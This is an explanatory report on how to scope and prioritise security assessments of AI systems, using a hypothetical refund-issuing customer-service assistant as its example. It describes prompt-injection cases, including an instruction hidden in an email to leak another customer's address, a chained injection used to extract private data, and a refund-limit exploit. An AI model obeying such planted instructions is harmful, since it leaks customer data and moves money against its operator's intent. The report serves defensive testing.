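# Scoping and prioritising security assessments of AI systems

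## The systems being tested and the kinds of assessment

A security assessment of an AI system is an authorised attempt to find out how somebody could make the system cause harm. The system is usually built around a large language model, a program that has been trained on a great deal of text and continues whatever text it receives. Because the model accepts any text, no team can try every input, so the people who commission an assessment have to decide what the testers will examine. Scoping (making that decision) and prioritising (choosing which tests within the scope come first) both depend on what surrounds the model.

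### Models and integrated systems

A bare model takes in text and returns text. Its output may be wrong, offensive or useful to a criminal, but the model cannot send a message or move money. Most companies that use a model make it part of an integrated system by connecting it to data, to tools (functions in other software that the model can call), and to permissions and filters. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to attack its own products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) divides the products the team tested into "models", typically available at a cloud address, and "systems", in which developers have built a model into an assistant, a plugin or another application.

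The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model used both as a creative writing assistant and to summarise patient records. A made-up detail that is welcome in a short story could mislead a doctor in a medical summary. Building a model into an application also gives attackers new ways in. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an application may expose its own data, in addition to inheriting the model's weaknesses.

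According to the Microsoft team, testers who look only at the model may find attacks that fail against the finished product, and they will probably miss weaknesses in the filters, databases and cloud resources around the model.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general claim that safety is not a property of a model. *AI safety is not a model property* (Berkman Klein Center, 2024) includes their comparison of a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some protective measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that placing them takes judgement. The reply is a useful correction for testing, because swapping the model can change a product's security even if nothing else changes. For example, a large model may be able to interpret malicious instructions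 written in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, when a small model cannot. Microsoft's testers also found that the larger models in the company's Phi-3 series followed instructions better, which may make their safety training easier to bypass with prompts.

*ClawSafety* (2026) supports a middle position with measurements. It reports 2,520 trials on five leading models acting as personal agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with someone's files and accounts. It concludes that safety depends on the combination of the model and its framework, the software that runs the model and its tools. So a good test result for a model is weak evidence about any particular product that contains it.

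### An example: the customer-service assistant

A hypothetical company uses a model as a customer service assistant. The assistant reads incoming email, searches internal documents, looks up customer records, sends replies and issues refunds of up to $200. The last two are its consequential actions, because a reply can carry information out of the company and a refund moves money.

Who can write to the sources the system reads matters just as much. Anyone with an email address can write to the inbox. Employees write the internal documents. The customer records contain what employees enter and details that customers supply themselves, such as a name or delivery address. The company trusts these people to very different degrees, but the model receives all their words as text in the same prompt, the full input from which it produces its answer.

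### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits the mixing of instructions and data in a model's input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and attributes the flaw to how developers build applications. They put their own instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt, then treat the answer as though the model had kept the two apart. But a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process reliably separates instructions from other text.

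David C's title makes a comparison with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. Programmers can prevent that attack with a parameterised query, which passes the typed text in a form the database can never interpret as an instruction. He knows of no equivalent for language models and thinks there may never be one.

NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's primary user and supplies instructions that override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the system will read, and the primary user is often the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The paper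 also foresaw attacks on an assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and sends email, which is close to the example here.

A direct injection against the customer-service assistant would have to come from someone entitled to instruct it, such as an employee who tells it to forget the refund limit. Anyone with an email address can attempt an indirect injection. For example, a stranger might write to ask about a late parcel and add, below the signature in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up another customer's record and paste the delivery address into the reply. If the assistant complies, it has used two permissions the company deliberately gave it, and no component has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

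An instruction planted in a customer email counts as indirect injection, whoever sent it. The classification is slightly awkward because the sender is also the person the assistant serves, but the assistant should take its instructions from the company and treat the email as material to answer.

The damage an attacker can do depends on the assistant's tools. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. He also passes on a design principle, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes text from that party. Applied strictly, this would remove the assistant's refund tool whenever it read a stranger's email, but handling refund requests from strangers is a large part of its job. The company therefore has to accept some risk to have the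 product, and an assessment can show how much.

The mechanism of such attacks is clearer than how often they succeed in 2026. *ClawGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents with tools, reports that instructions planted in web pages and local files are already largely ineffective against models with strong safety training. Instructions planted in tools, or in the add-on packages known as skills, still work well because the harmful step looks like part of what the tool is for. *ClawSafety* tested email separately and found that attacks through it succeeded more often than those through web content but less often than those through skills. Neither result establishes how often attacks would succeed against a particular company's assistant, because a benchmark holds a limited collection of attacks and, as David C observes of filters that block known phrases, an attacker can reword an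 attack in endless ways.

### Threat model, trust boundary and attack path

Three terms from security engineering turn worries of this kind into something testers can work on.

A threat model specifies who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which assets are at stake. For the assistant, one threat model might describe a fraudster who wants refunds, can send unlimited emails and has never seen the company's documents. Another might describe a resentful employee who can edit those documents. A system that withstands the fraudster may fail immediately against the employee. NIST classifies attackers' capabilities by what they control: the training data, the queries, the resources that the model reads while in use, or the model itself. The fraudster controls one of the resources that the model reads, his own emails.

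For each attack, the Microsoft team records the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that let them work and the resulting impact. The team plays both hostile actors and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, so its scheme covers more than a threat model in the strict sense.

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The assistant has one where outside email enters the prompt and another where the model's output becomes a command to the refund tool. Conventional software can enforce the boundary at the refund tool, for instance by rejecting any refund above $200 whatever the model requests. Nothing enforces a boundary inside the prompt, for the reason David C gives.

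An attack path is a sequence of steps from something an attacker controls to a harmful result. The parcel email example has a short path, from email to prompt to record lookup to reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a longer one from one of their own operations. They first injected prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used another injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. Running the script let them extract private user data. Testing any single step would have revealed much less than testing the whole sequence did.

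### Kinds of assessment

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare systems or versions. For the assistant, it could be a set of malicious emails, scored by how many contain instructions that the assistant follows. The Microsoft team argues that red-teaming is different, because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that somebody has already defined.

*Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) defines three further kinds of assessment and adapts them to AI. In a vulnerability assessment, testers look broadly for known weaknesses without exploiting them. They list the components, including datasets and model versions, match the list against published attacks, scan for faults and review the existing controls. On the assistant, they might find an outdated software library and refund credentials with wider rights than the job requires, but they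 would not learn whether an attacker could combine the two.

In a penetration test, testers attack selected components under agreed limits, usually on a copy of the system, and show what a successful attack would achieve. For example, a tester might try to get a forbidden refund from a copy of the assistant using only email. The success of an attack on an AI system is often a matter of degree. Harguess and Ward give the example of an attack that lowers a classifier's accuracy by 10%, and whether that matters depends on the application.

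In a red-team exercise, testers act as a realistic adversary with a set objective. They study the target, obtain the model or build a substitute, develop an attack on it, launch the attack and analyse the impact, often without the defenders' knowledge. If the objective were one customer's record, the team might phone a support employee instead of writing to the assistant. According to ATO Pathways, a site that reproduces US government security controls, such exercises extend the aims of penetration testing and may include deceiving staff.

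Harguess and Ward arrange these three as an inverted pyramid, an image borrowed from Joe Vest and James Tubberville. The broad vulnerability assessment is at the top, and the work becomes deeper and more realistic towards the red-team exercise at the bottom. They still call the exercise "comprehensive", as does NIST's glossary entry for *red team exercise*. The word can mislead, because a team that pursues one objective by one successful route may leave most other routes untried.

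Comprehensive red-teaming here means a broad adversarial search for ways a system can fail, including ways nobody listed beforehand. An audit checks something against a stated question or requirement. A targeted security audit is a time-limited assessment of named parts or risks of a system, meant to answer a stated security question. For the assistant, the question could be whether text in an incoming email can trigger a refund that the company's rules forbid.

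### Where the term "red-teaming" comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports that the US military was formally using the term by the 1960s, for the people who modelled Soviet behaviour.

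The practice entered computer security in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s, companies hired "tiger teams" to do much the same work. After the September 2001 attacks, the exercises expanded to cover buildings and staff as well as networks.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red-teaming to AI, and Microsoft formed its AI red team the same year. The term reached a wide audience in August 2023, when thousands of people at the DEF CON hacker conference signed up to test eight language models. Their tasks included getting a model to answer a maths problem wrongly or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that events like this reduced "red-teaming" to clever prompting,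 and that the term lost much of its security meaning. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes restoring the link to security by treating AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. There is still disagreement about what red-teaming should aim at.

### What a label leaves open

Even settled terms leave much of what testers will do unspecified. The definitions under NIST's *penetration testing* entry include two that describe very different tests of the same assistant. In one, the assessors use all available documentation, including design and source code, and in the other they imitate real attackers.

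Whoever commissions an assessment sets its scope by choosing its goal, its coverage, how long the testers have and what access they get. The goal is the question the assessment should answer. Coverage is how many of the relevant components, attack routes and harms the testers examine, and it trades off against depth, which is how rigorously they test each one. Access is what the testers are given, such as accounts, documents, source code or logs. It differs from the system's reach, which is what the system itself can read, change or contact.

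Ranking the tests is a separate task. Two teams with the same goal, coverage, time and access could still disagree about whether to test the assistant's refunds or its customer records first.

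## The question an assessment is meant to answer

A company needs a targeted security audit if it only wants to know whether an incoming email can make its customer-service assistant issue a forbidden refund. If it wants to know what might go wrong with the assistant in general, it needs comprehensive red-teaming. The choice affects what the testers count as success, when they can stop and what they can claim in their report.

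Auditors succeed when they can answer the question, whether the answer is yes or no. Some questions can be answered firmly. The auditors can confirm that the $200 limit holds by reading the refund tool's code. It is harder to find out whether an email can get a $50 refund for somebody who never bought anything. If the model decides who is entitled to a refund, the auditors have only the results of the attacks they tried. They can prove that such a refund is possible by getting one, but they cannot rule it out even if a hundred attacks fail.

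Comprehensive red-teaming succeeds when it finds failures the company did not know about. If it finds none, the system may be sound or the team may have searched badly. CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024, warns that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. It recommends reading the results as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions. The same limit applies to an audit that relies on attacks, but the auditors make a narrower claim, so a reader can check it against the list of tests.

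Auditors can stop once they have run the agreed tests. If the question is whether any email can work, the first success answers it, so the company should say beforehand whether it also wants to know how many other emails would work. Red-teaming has no natural end, so the team stops when it runs out of time or money, or when new attempts keep producing failures it has already found. The team therefore needs to report where it looked as well as what it found. How confident the reader should be is a separate question, and assessors sometimes express the answer as a level of assurance.

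| | Targeted security audit | Comprehensive red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Settle a stated security question | Find ways the system can fail, including ways nobody listed |
| Coverage | Named parts or risks; the rest is out of scope on purpose | As many components, attack routes and harms as the team can examine |
| Time | A fixed period, sized to the agreed tests | Usually longer or repeated, with the end set by budget |
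| Access | Whatever the question requires | Often a mixture, so that different testers notice different things |

### Two uses of one term

A company that orders "red-teaming" may not get the activity in the right-hand column. In computer security, a red team often pursues a single objective, while a penetration tester is more likely to work through the whole application. LevelBlue's *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems* applies this distinction to AI. LevelBlue sells both of the services the article describes, through its testing team, SpiderLabs.

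One service is an "architecture-led" penetration test. The testers start from the system's design, using diagrams, component lists and test accounts. They look for places where someone could abuse a trust boundary. On the assistant, they would examine the email intake, the document search, the customer records and the refund tool. Their report ties each weakness to a component and suggests a fix. LevelBlue recommends this service to clients who want coverage, for example before a product goes live.

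The other service, a "threat-led" assessment, is a red-team exercise in the sense already described, with an objective such as stealing customer data. The client's security staff may also take part, to test whether they notice the attack. The report is a narrative of how the attack progressed, which controls failed and what the staff missed.

Neither service is comprehensive red-teaming as defined above. The threat-led team imitates one kind of attacker and may leave most of the assistant untested. The architecture-led testers cover every major component, but they look for security faults and would probably ignore a reply that humiliates a customer. Their test is not a targeted audit either, because it is too broad and is not meant to answer a single question.

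LevelBlue advises many clients to buy the penetration test first and the red-team assessment later. That may be sensible, but one would expect a seller of both to recommend it, and the article gives no results from either. The article is better evidence of how practitioners use the two terms than of what the services achieve. Its warning about two kinds of poor work is useful whoever does the testing. Testers can run a checklist of known attacks without understanding the system, or they can demonstrate one clever prompt without establishing that it matters.

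Security specialists do not distinguish between the terms consistently either. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites a definition that gives the red team the broader job of mapping the space of vulnerabilities from an attacker's point of view, while penetration testers actively try to find vulnerabilities in a computer system.

In AI the term is even looser and often covers any attempt to make a model produce unwanted outputs. Participants in the CSET workshop generally agreed that the work involves adversarial methods, though some researchers dispute that. The participants also acknowledged that there were no established best practices.

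### What red-teaming should aim at

The confusion over words reflects a disagreement about whether red-teaming needs an adversary. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Anusha Sinha, Keltin Grimes and five colleagues argue that imitating adversaries is the defining feature of the practice. Attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness lies in the model or in ordinary software, so a team that attacks only the model is not imitating a real attacker. Red-teaming is also expensive and there are many possible weaknesses, so the team should focus on those that a real attacker would probably exploit. To do this, it should write down a threat model and keep to it.

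The paper supports its criticism of current practice with a review of 99 published papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. However, none of the AI papers reported agreeing terms with the host beforehand, scanning the system or exploiting conventional software. The review covers only published research, and companies' private exercises may differ.

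*From Firewalls to Frontiers* also sets out the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own institutions, such as separate centres for reporting flaws. On that view, making AI red-teaming follow the model of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. The paper replies that an attacker faces a single system, however experts classify its parts. Components that are each secure can be vulnerable in combination, and a system with proper controls can be secure even if its components are not.

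The reply is persuasive about attacks, but some failures have no attacker. If the assistant turns down valid refund requests because customers write poor English, a team imitating a fraudster has no reason to notice. The paper acknowledges that cyber red-teaming has traditionally dealt with harms to organisations, and it advises teams to consult psychologists, sociologists or other experts when the goals include wider harms. This adds expertise, but the exercise is still adversarial.

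Majumdar and colleagues regard red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking and object to treating it strictly as a contest to find as many breaches as possible. Their central question is what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. They would ask it at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the relevant field would take part alongside engineers. Testing of the model itself would continue as a smaller, "micro-level" activity.

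For the assistant, such a team would start by asking, before anyone had written code, whether a language model should issue refunds at all. If the company decided that the model should only draft refunds for an employee to approve, it would remove a whole class of attacks with less effort than any later test could. But the exercise has no obvious boundary, and it would be hard to tell whether the team had done it well. Majumdar and colleagues doubt whether all cybersecurity methods will transfer to systems that behave probabilistically, and they expect their framework to require changes in how organisations work.

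A third position is that an assessment should aim for breadth. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, concede that AI red-teaming lacks a coherent theory, but infer from existing practice that its primary objective is a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", meaning all the harms it could produce. They propose inviting the public to take part because they think a developer's own staff are badly placed to get that view. Staff, they argue, may know too much about the system, resemble one another too closely and prefer their own categories of harm to those that users would name.

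The paper describes three exercises from 2024, run by or with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that employs several of the co-authors. In the first, 457 US residents enrolled to attack three language models. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The 30 highest scorers formed the pool for the second exercise, held at a security conference, where testers worked from six categories of risk. The third, led from Singapore, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

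Recruiting widely should bring in attacks that a small team would not think of, but in all three exercises the organisers chose the kinds of failure before the testers arrived, so the range of harms was only as wide as the organisers' list. No complete inventory of harms exists to measure a search against, so "comprehensive" can describe only what a team intended.

The position a company should follow depends partly on when it tests. The questions Majumdar and colleagues raise are most useful while the design can still change. Once the assistant can move money and read private records, a security team has good reason to start with realistic attackers. A wider group can then look for harms that attackers would not try to cause.

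### Earlier practice and a list of questions

These disagreements were visible in some of the best-known early exercises. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and colleagues compared six of them, which tested models including Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The exercises date from 2023 or earlier, so they are not a guide to what the companies do now.

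Some exercises had specific goals, such as assessing risks to national security, but more had broad ones, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. The organisers hoped that broad instructions would produce varied attacks, but when time was short, some testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harder kinds may have gone untested. Recruits from crowdworking sites and live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises that used experts ran for six or seven months. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

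A vague goal can therefore give narrower coverage than a list would. But detailed instructions can steer testers away from the unexpected. In every case, the red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The paper treats this as a trade-off organisers must manage. It also surveyed 104 research papers and found no agreed definition of red-teaming.

The paper turns its findings into a bank of questions for anyone planning an exercise. The questions to settle beforehand include:

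- Which version of the system will the team test, and what safeguards does it already have?
- Is the aim to illustrate a handful of weaknesses, to identify a broad range of them or to assess the risk of a specific one?
- If there is a specific weakness, why does it take priority over others, and how much risk is acceptable?
- How will anyone judge whether the exercise succeeded?
- Who is on the team, and what are its members likely to overlook?

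The question about aims separates the two activities in the table. Assessing a specific weakness is close to a targeted audit, while identifying a broad range of weaknesses is close to comprehensive red-teaming. Other questions include whether the exercise has a time limit, whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's, and who must fix the problems afterwards. The question bank is a proposal that its creators planned to improve by testing it with practitioners. Three of them, Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari, later co-wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, whose requirement for an explicit threat model is one way to address the lack of structure they had found.

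The 2024 paper also cites a warning by the researchers Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit". People who see it as one may share less information about possible vulnerabilities. This is probably because employees who expect a grade have a motive to keep quiet about their concerns. A company can use adversarial methods to answer an audit question, but it should tell its staff whether they are taking part in an audit or a red-teaming exercise, and it should not present an open-ended search as a passed audit.

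### How OpenAI sets the scope of a campaign

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has made these choices with outside experts. It calls each exercise a campaign, meaning a scoped effort to test one model or system, or one issue of concern.

Staff begin planning by asking what the company still does not know about the model and which threat models the testers should consider. They then list areas to test, drawing on early evaluation results, past trouble with content policies and the uses they expect. Ideally, each area comes with a hypothesis that answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the customer-service assistant, one hypothesis would be that a stranger could get it to disclose a customer's home address by writing to the inbox.

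OpenAI recruits testers according to the areas it wants to test. For GPT-4, it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. OpenAI then chooses a version of the model to suit the question. Testers can use an early version without safeguards to find out what the model is capable of, or a version with safeguards to find out whether they work. Finally, OpenAI gives the testers an interface, instructions and a format for recording what they find.

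The instructions can let testers explore freely, or they can specify the areas, threat models and form of the results. A "campaign" can therefore be a broad search or something close to an audit. Internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the model best. Outside experts can narrow or widen the list later, which partly answers Kennedy and colleagues' objection to developers' own categories, though the developer's view still comes first.

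After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each finding. If none does, they decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. For example, testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when replying. The company then built automated tests to detect departures from the approved voices. In an open-ended search, people may decide that something is a failure only after they have seen it. Auditors need to know beforehand what counts as a failure, or they cannot answer their question. A red-team discovery can also become the subject of a later audit.

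Ahmad and colleagues describe their own employer's methods and do not measure how well their scoping works. They say that the approach takes a lot of time and money, and that a result can go out of date when the model changes.

### Two scope statements for the assistant

As a targeted audit, an assessment of the customer-service assistant could have this scope:

> Over ten working days, two testers will find out whether text in an incoming email can make the assistant issue a refund that the company's written rules forbid. They will test the email intake, the model, its instructions and the refund tool, on a copy of the current release that moves no real money. They will examine customer records only where the assistant uses them to decide on a refund, and they will not test the document search. The company will supply the refund rules, the assistant's instructions, the refund tool's source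 code and the logs. Any forbidden refund counts as a failure, whatever its size. The testers will complete the agreed set of attacks even if an early one succeeds. If they notice another weakness, they will report it without pursuing it. Their report will answer the question for this release and list every attack they tried.

As comprehensive red-teaming, the statement changes in almost every respect:

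> A team of six, including a fraud investigator and a former customer-service worker, will spend eight weeks looking for ways the assistant could harm the company, its customers or anyone else, through an attack or in ordinary use. Every part of a test copy is in scope, including the document search, the customer records and the employees who handle the assistant's mistakes. Three members will start with only what a customer can see, and the other three will have documents and logs. The team will choose its own lines of attack. Each week it will review its findings with the company and move away from areas that keep producing the same failure. A finding counts if the team can explain who would suffer and how, even if no rule forbids the behaviour. The report will list the areas the team did and did not examine and the failures it found, without claiming that the list of failures is complete.

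Suppose a tester discovers that an email from a stranger can extract another customer's address. The red team would treat this as a major result and look for variations. The auditors, who were asked about refunds, would mention it and return to those, so a company that chose too narrow a question would learn less than it needed to. Both groups' questions start from harm to someone rather than from a technique, as Microsoft's red team advises.

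The audit is easier to judge because the company has written refund rules. CSET suggests that testers could sometimes reduce their task by strictly limiting what a model may do, instead of trying to list everything it must not do. For example, the company could let the assistant's replies mention only details of the sender's own orders. Any other customer's details in a reply would then be a failure, and testers would not have to argue over each case.

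Someone must also have the authority to decide what these paragraphs say. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes this as a joint task. The host organisation defines the scope, the desired outcomes, the attackers of concern and the kind of report it wants. The testers advise from experience, then give priority to the host's goals and stay within the agreed bounds. All this belongs in the rules of engagement, the agreed limits on what the testers and the system under test may do.

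### Where a 2026 agenda ranks the work

There is some expert support for writing shared specifications for both red-teaming and assessment. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) gathered the views of more than 20 experts on what the field should do next. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second on the published list of the most cost-effective projects but were not among the ten most important. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance.

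The red-teaming item concerns exercises at AI laboratories that face the most capable state attackers, who might steal a model or sabotage its development. It has little to do with products like the assistant. The auditing item is broader, covering AI systems as well as companies, and includes red-teaming, penetration testing and code review among the methods an assessor might use. This fits with using adversarial methods to answer an audit question, even though red-teaming as a whole is not an audit.

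The ranking is fragile. Fourteen workshop participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those ratings to a scale on which a 5 counts for 100 and a 4 for 10. If one participant had rated the auditing protocols 4 instead of 5, the protocols' average would have fallen by at least six points, enough to drop them from the ten most important projects. To estimate cost-effectiveness, the researchers divided importance by the effort required, as judged by seven other experts, and by one plus the number of existing efforts. In the appendix, auditing protocols score 1.74 on that measure and red-teaming specifications score 1.27, yet the published cost-effectiveness list omits the auditing protocols.

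Some of the agenda's co-authors also stand to gain from it. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI laboratories and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and hold equity in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents, and other recommendations in the agenda concern such monitoring. Gekker and colleagues disclose these interests and acknowledge that adopting the recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. RAND, the research organisation that employs several co-authors, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked whether the method could have favoured the interested parties.

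## How much is tested and how thoroughly

The two scope statements for the customer-service assistant differ in both coverage and depth. An assessment can have a lot of one and little of the other. In five days, one tester could try a few attacks on every part of the assistant, or spend the whole time on refunds and never open a customer record.

### Grades of coverage and depth

NIST's *Special Publication 800-53A* is a guide to assessing the security controls, or safeguards, of US government computer systems. It grades coverage and depth separately, each as basic, focused or comprehensive. The definitions used here come from the fourth revision (2014). *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) replaced it and keeps the three grades.

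NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, a companion to the older revisions, describes what an assessor does at each grade.

| Grade | Coverage | Depth when reading a document | Depth when watching a mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A representative sample of the items | Review it for required content and obvious errors | Observe whether it appears to work as intended |
| Focused | The basic sample, plus specific items that matter to the objective | Study it more closely for better evidence | Inspect it by investigating actively |
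| Comprehensive | A larger sample still | Analyse it in detail, to have strong grounds for thinking it correct and complete | Analyse it thoroughly, following up what the earlier steps revealed |

Comprehensive coverage is still only a sample. NIST asks for a "sufficiently large" one, and the assessor has to decide how large that is.

For tests, the glossary in the 2014 revision defines the grades by how much the tester knows about the system's internal workings. Basic (black-box) testing assumes no knowledge, focused (grey-box) testing assumes some, and comprehensive (white-box) testing assumes substantial knowledge. These definitions combine rigour and access, which are better recorded separately. Someone who attacks the assistant from outside for six weeks may test it more rigorously than someone who has the source code for an afternoon.

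Suppose the company pays for five days of testing. A broad, shallow test covers all seven main parts of the assistant: the email intake, the model, its instructions, the document search, the customer records, the reply tool and the refund tool. The tester reads the documentation for each part once, checks the part's settings against it, and sends ten published injection attacks through each source of text. She discovers that every employee can edit the refund rules in the internal documents. None of her ten attack emails produces a forbidden refund. In NIST's terms, this test has comprehensive coverage and basic depth.

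A narrow, deep test would spend the same five days on the route from an incoming email to a refund. The tester reads the refund tool's code, writes emails tailored to this assistant's instructions, and rewrites them each time they fail. On the fourth day he notices that the $200 limit applies to each refund, not to each order. An email that describes one damaged parcel as four damaged items gets four refunds. The first tester would have found this only by luck, but the second tester never learns who can edit the refund rules.

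### What coverage is a share of

A claim to have covered 80% of a system means little unless the testers say what total they are using. For ordinary software, the total might be the number of components or the number of known vulnerabilities to check for. An AI system has several possible totals, and the choice greatly affects how thorough the same work appears.

Components are the easiest to count. The broad test covered all seven, but the flaw in the refund limit was in how the model used a tool that worked as programmed.

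For injection attacks, trust boundaries are a better total to measure coverage against, because an attacker has to get text across at least one of them. The assistant has three ways in (emails, internal documents and customer records) and two ways out (the reply tool and the refund tool), so there are six routes from an input to a tool. The accuracy of this count depends on how well the company knows its own system.

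The number of attack classes depends on how attacks are grouped. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that organises contests in attacking AI models. A language model labelled the strategies in each submission, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which another model and some manual checking reduced to 27 strategies. A team that tried one attack of each of the 27 kinds could claim to have covered all 27 classes, or 27 of nearly 1,000.

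The competition also shows that the gap between two models can shrink when testers count the harmful actions attackers achieve instead of the share of attempts that succeed. Attackers had 37 harmful actions to aim for in the main rounds. Only 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a ratio of 17 to 1. But attackers got Opus to carry out 13 of the 37 actions at least once, and Gemini all 37, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. A company that could not tolerate even one occurrence of some harm would care more about the second comparison. Both comparisons depend on which harms the organisers chose.

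Testers cannot measure coverage as a share of all possible inputs, because there are too many. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different texts of just 20 tokens. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an account of the same contest by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists efficient coverage of this "enormous space" among the field's unsolved problems.

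In practice, testers run a sample of attacks from a list and rely on the list being a good one. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) built an automated test from Red Queen, an existing attack in which the user pretends to want help preventing a crime in order to get instructions for committing it. The original researchers had combined 40 scenarios with 14 categories of harm to make 560 attacks. *AVISE* used 25 of these, picked by hand, because running hundreds of similar attacks is not always feasible. That is under 5% of a list that covers a single technique. The sample was enough to show that all nine models tested were vulnerable to some degree, but if they had resisted all 25 attacks, the result would have been much harder to interpret.

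The number of runs needed grows with the number of routes, strategies and repetitions. Testing the assistant's six routes with one attack from each of the 27 strategies takes 162 tests. Running each test 20 times, to allow for the model's randomness, takes 3,240 runs. A team limited to 600 runs has to rank the routes, strategies and repetitions to choose what to drop, and it should report what it dropped.

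### What a catalogue can certify

Many teams take their list of attack classes from a public catalogue. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes Top 10 lists of serious risks, including one for applications built on language models. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a much longer catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems, arranged by the attacker's goal. Both change over time, so a report that relies on either should name the edition.

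A completed catalogue shows that the testers considered every entry. This is useful because people forget things when they are tired. Readers can also compare two reports that use the same headings, or notice that an entry is missing from one.

A catalogue of risks can show which ones testers covered, but not how thoroughly they tested each one, a distinction NIST calls coverage and depth. For example, prompt injection is a single entry in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications, yet it covers most of what a stranger could do to the assistant being tested. One tester might tick it off after sending a single email, and another after sending a thousand.

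A catalogue also cannot show that nothing is missing, because its entries describe attacks that somebody has already recognised. The Microsoft team makes the same objection to treating benchmarks as red-teaming. The flaw in the refund limit, for example, comes from one company's refund rule. A catalogue might prompt a tester to ask whether the assistant has too much power, but the tester would still have to find the flaw.

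NIST takes a similar view of its own, much larger catalogue of controls. When it announced the 2021 draft of the fifth revision of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*, it warned that control assessments "are not about checklists" or simple pass/fail results.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

If a tester sends the assistant 60 malicious emails and none produces a forbidden refund, the assistant may be perfectly secure, or it may still fail occasionally.

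Let *p* be the chance that an email succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is reasonably compatible with no successes, statisticians usually set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 60 attempts, this 95% upper bound is about 4.9%. If the true success rate were higher, 60 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20. The bound does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 4.9%, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

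Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can send more than one email. At 5% per email, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The table gives the upper bound on the success rate for tests of different sizes in which no attack succeeded, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts if the true rate were at that bound.

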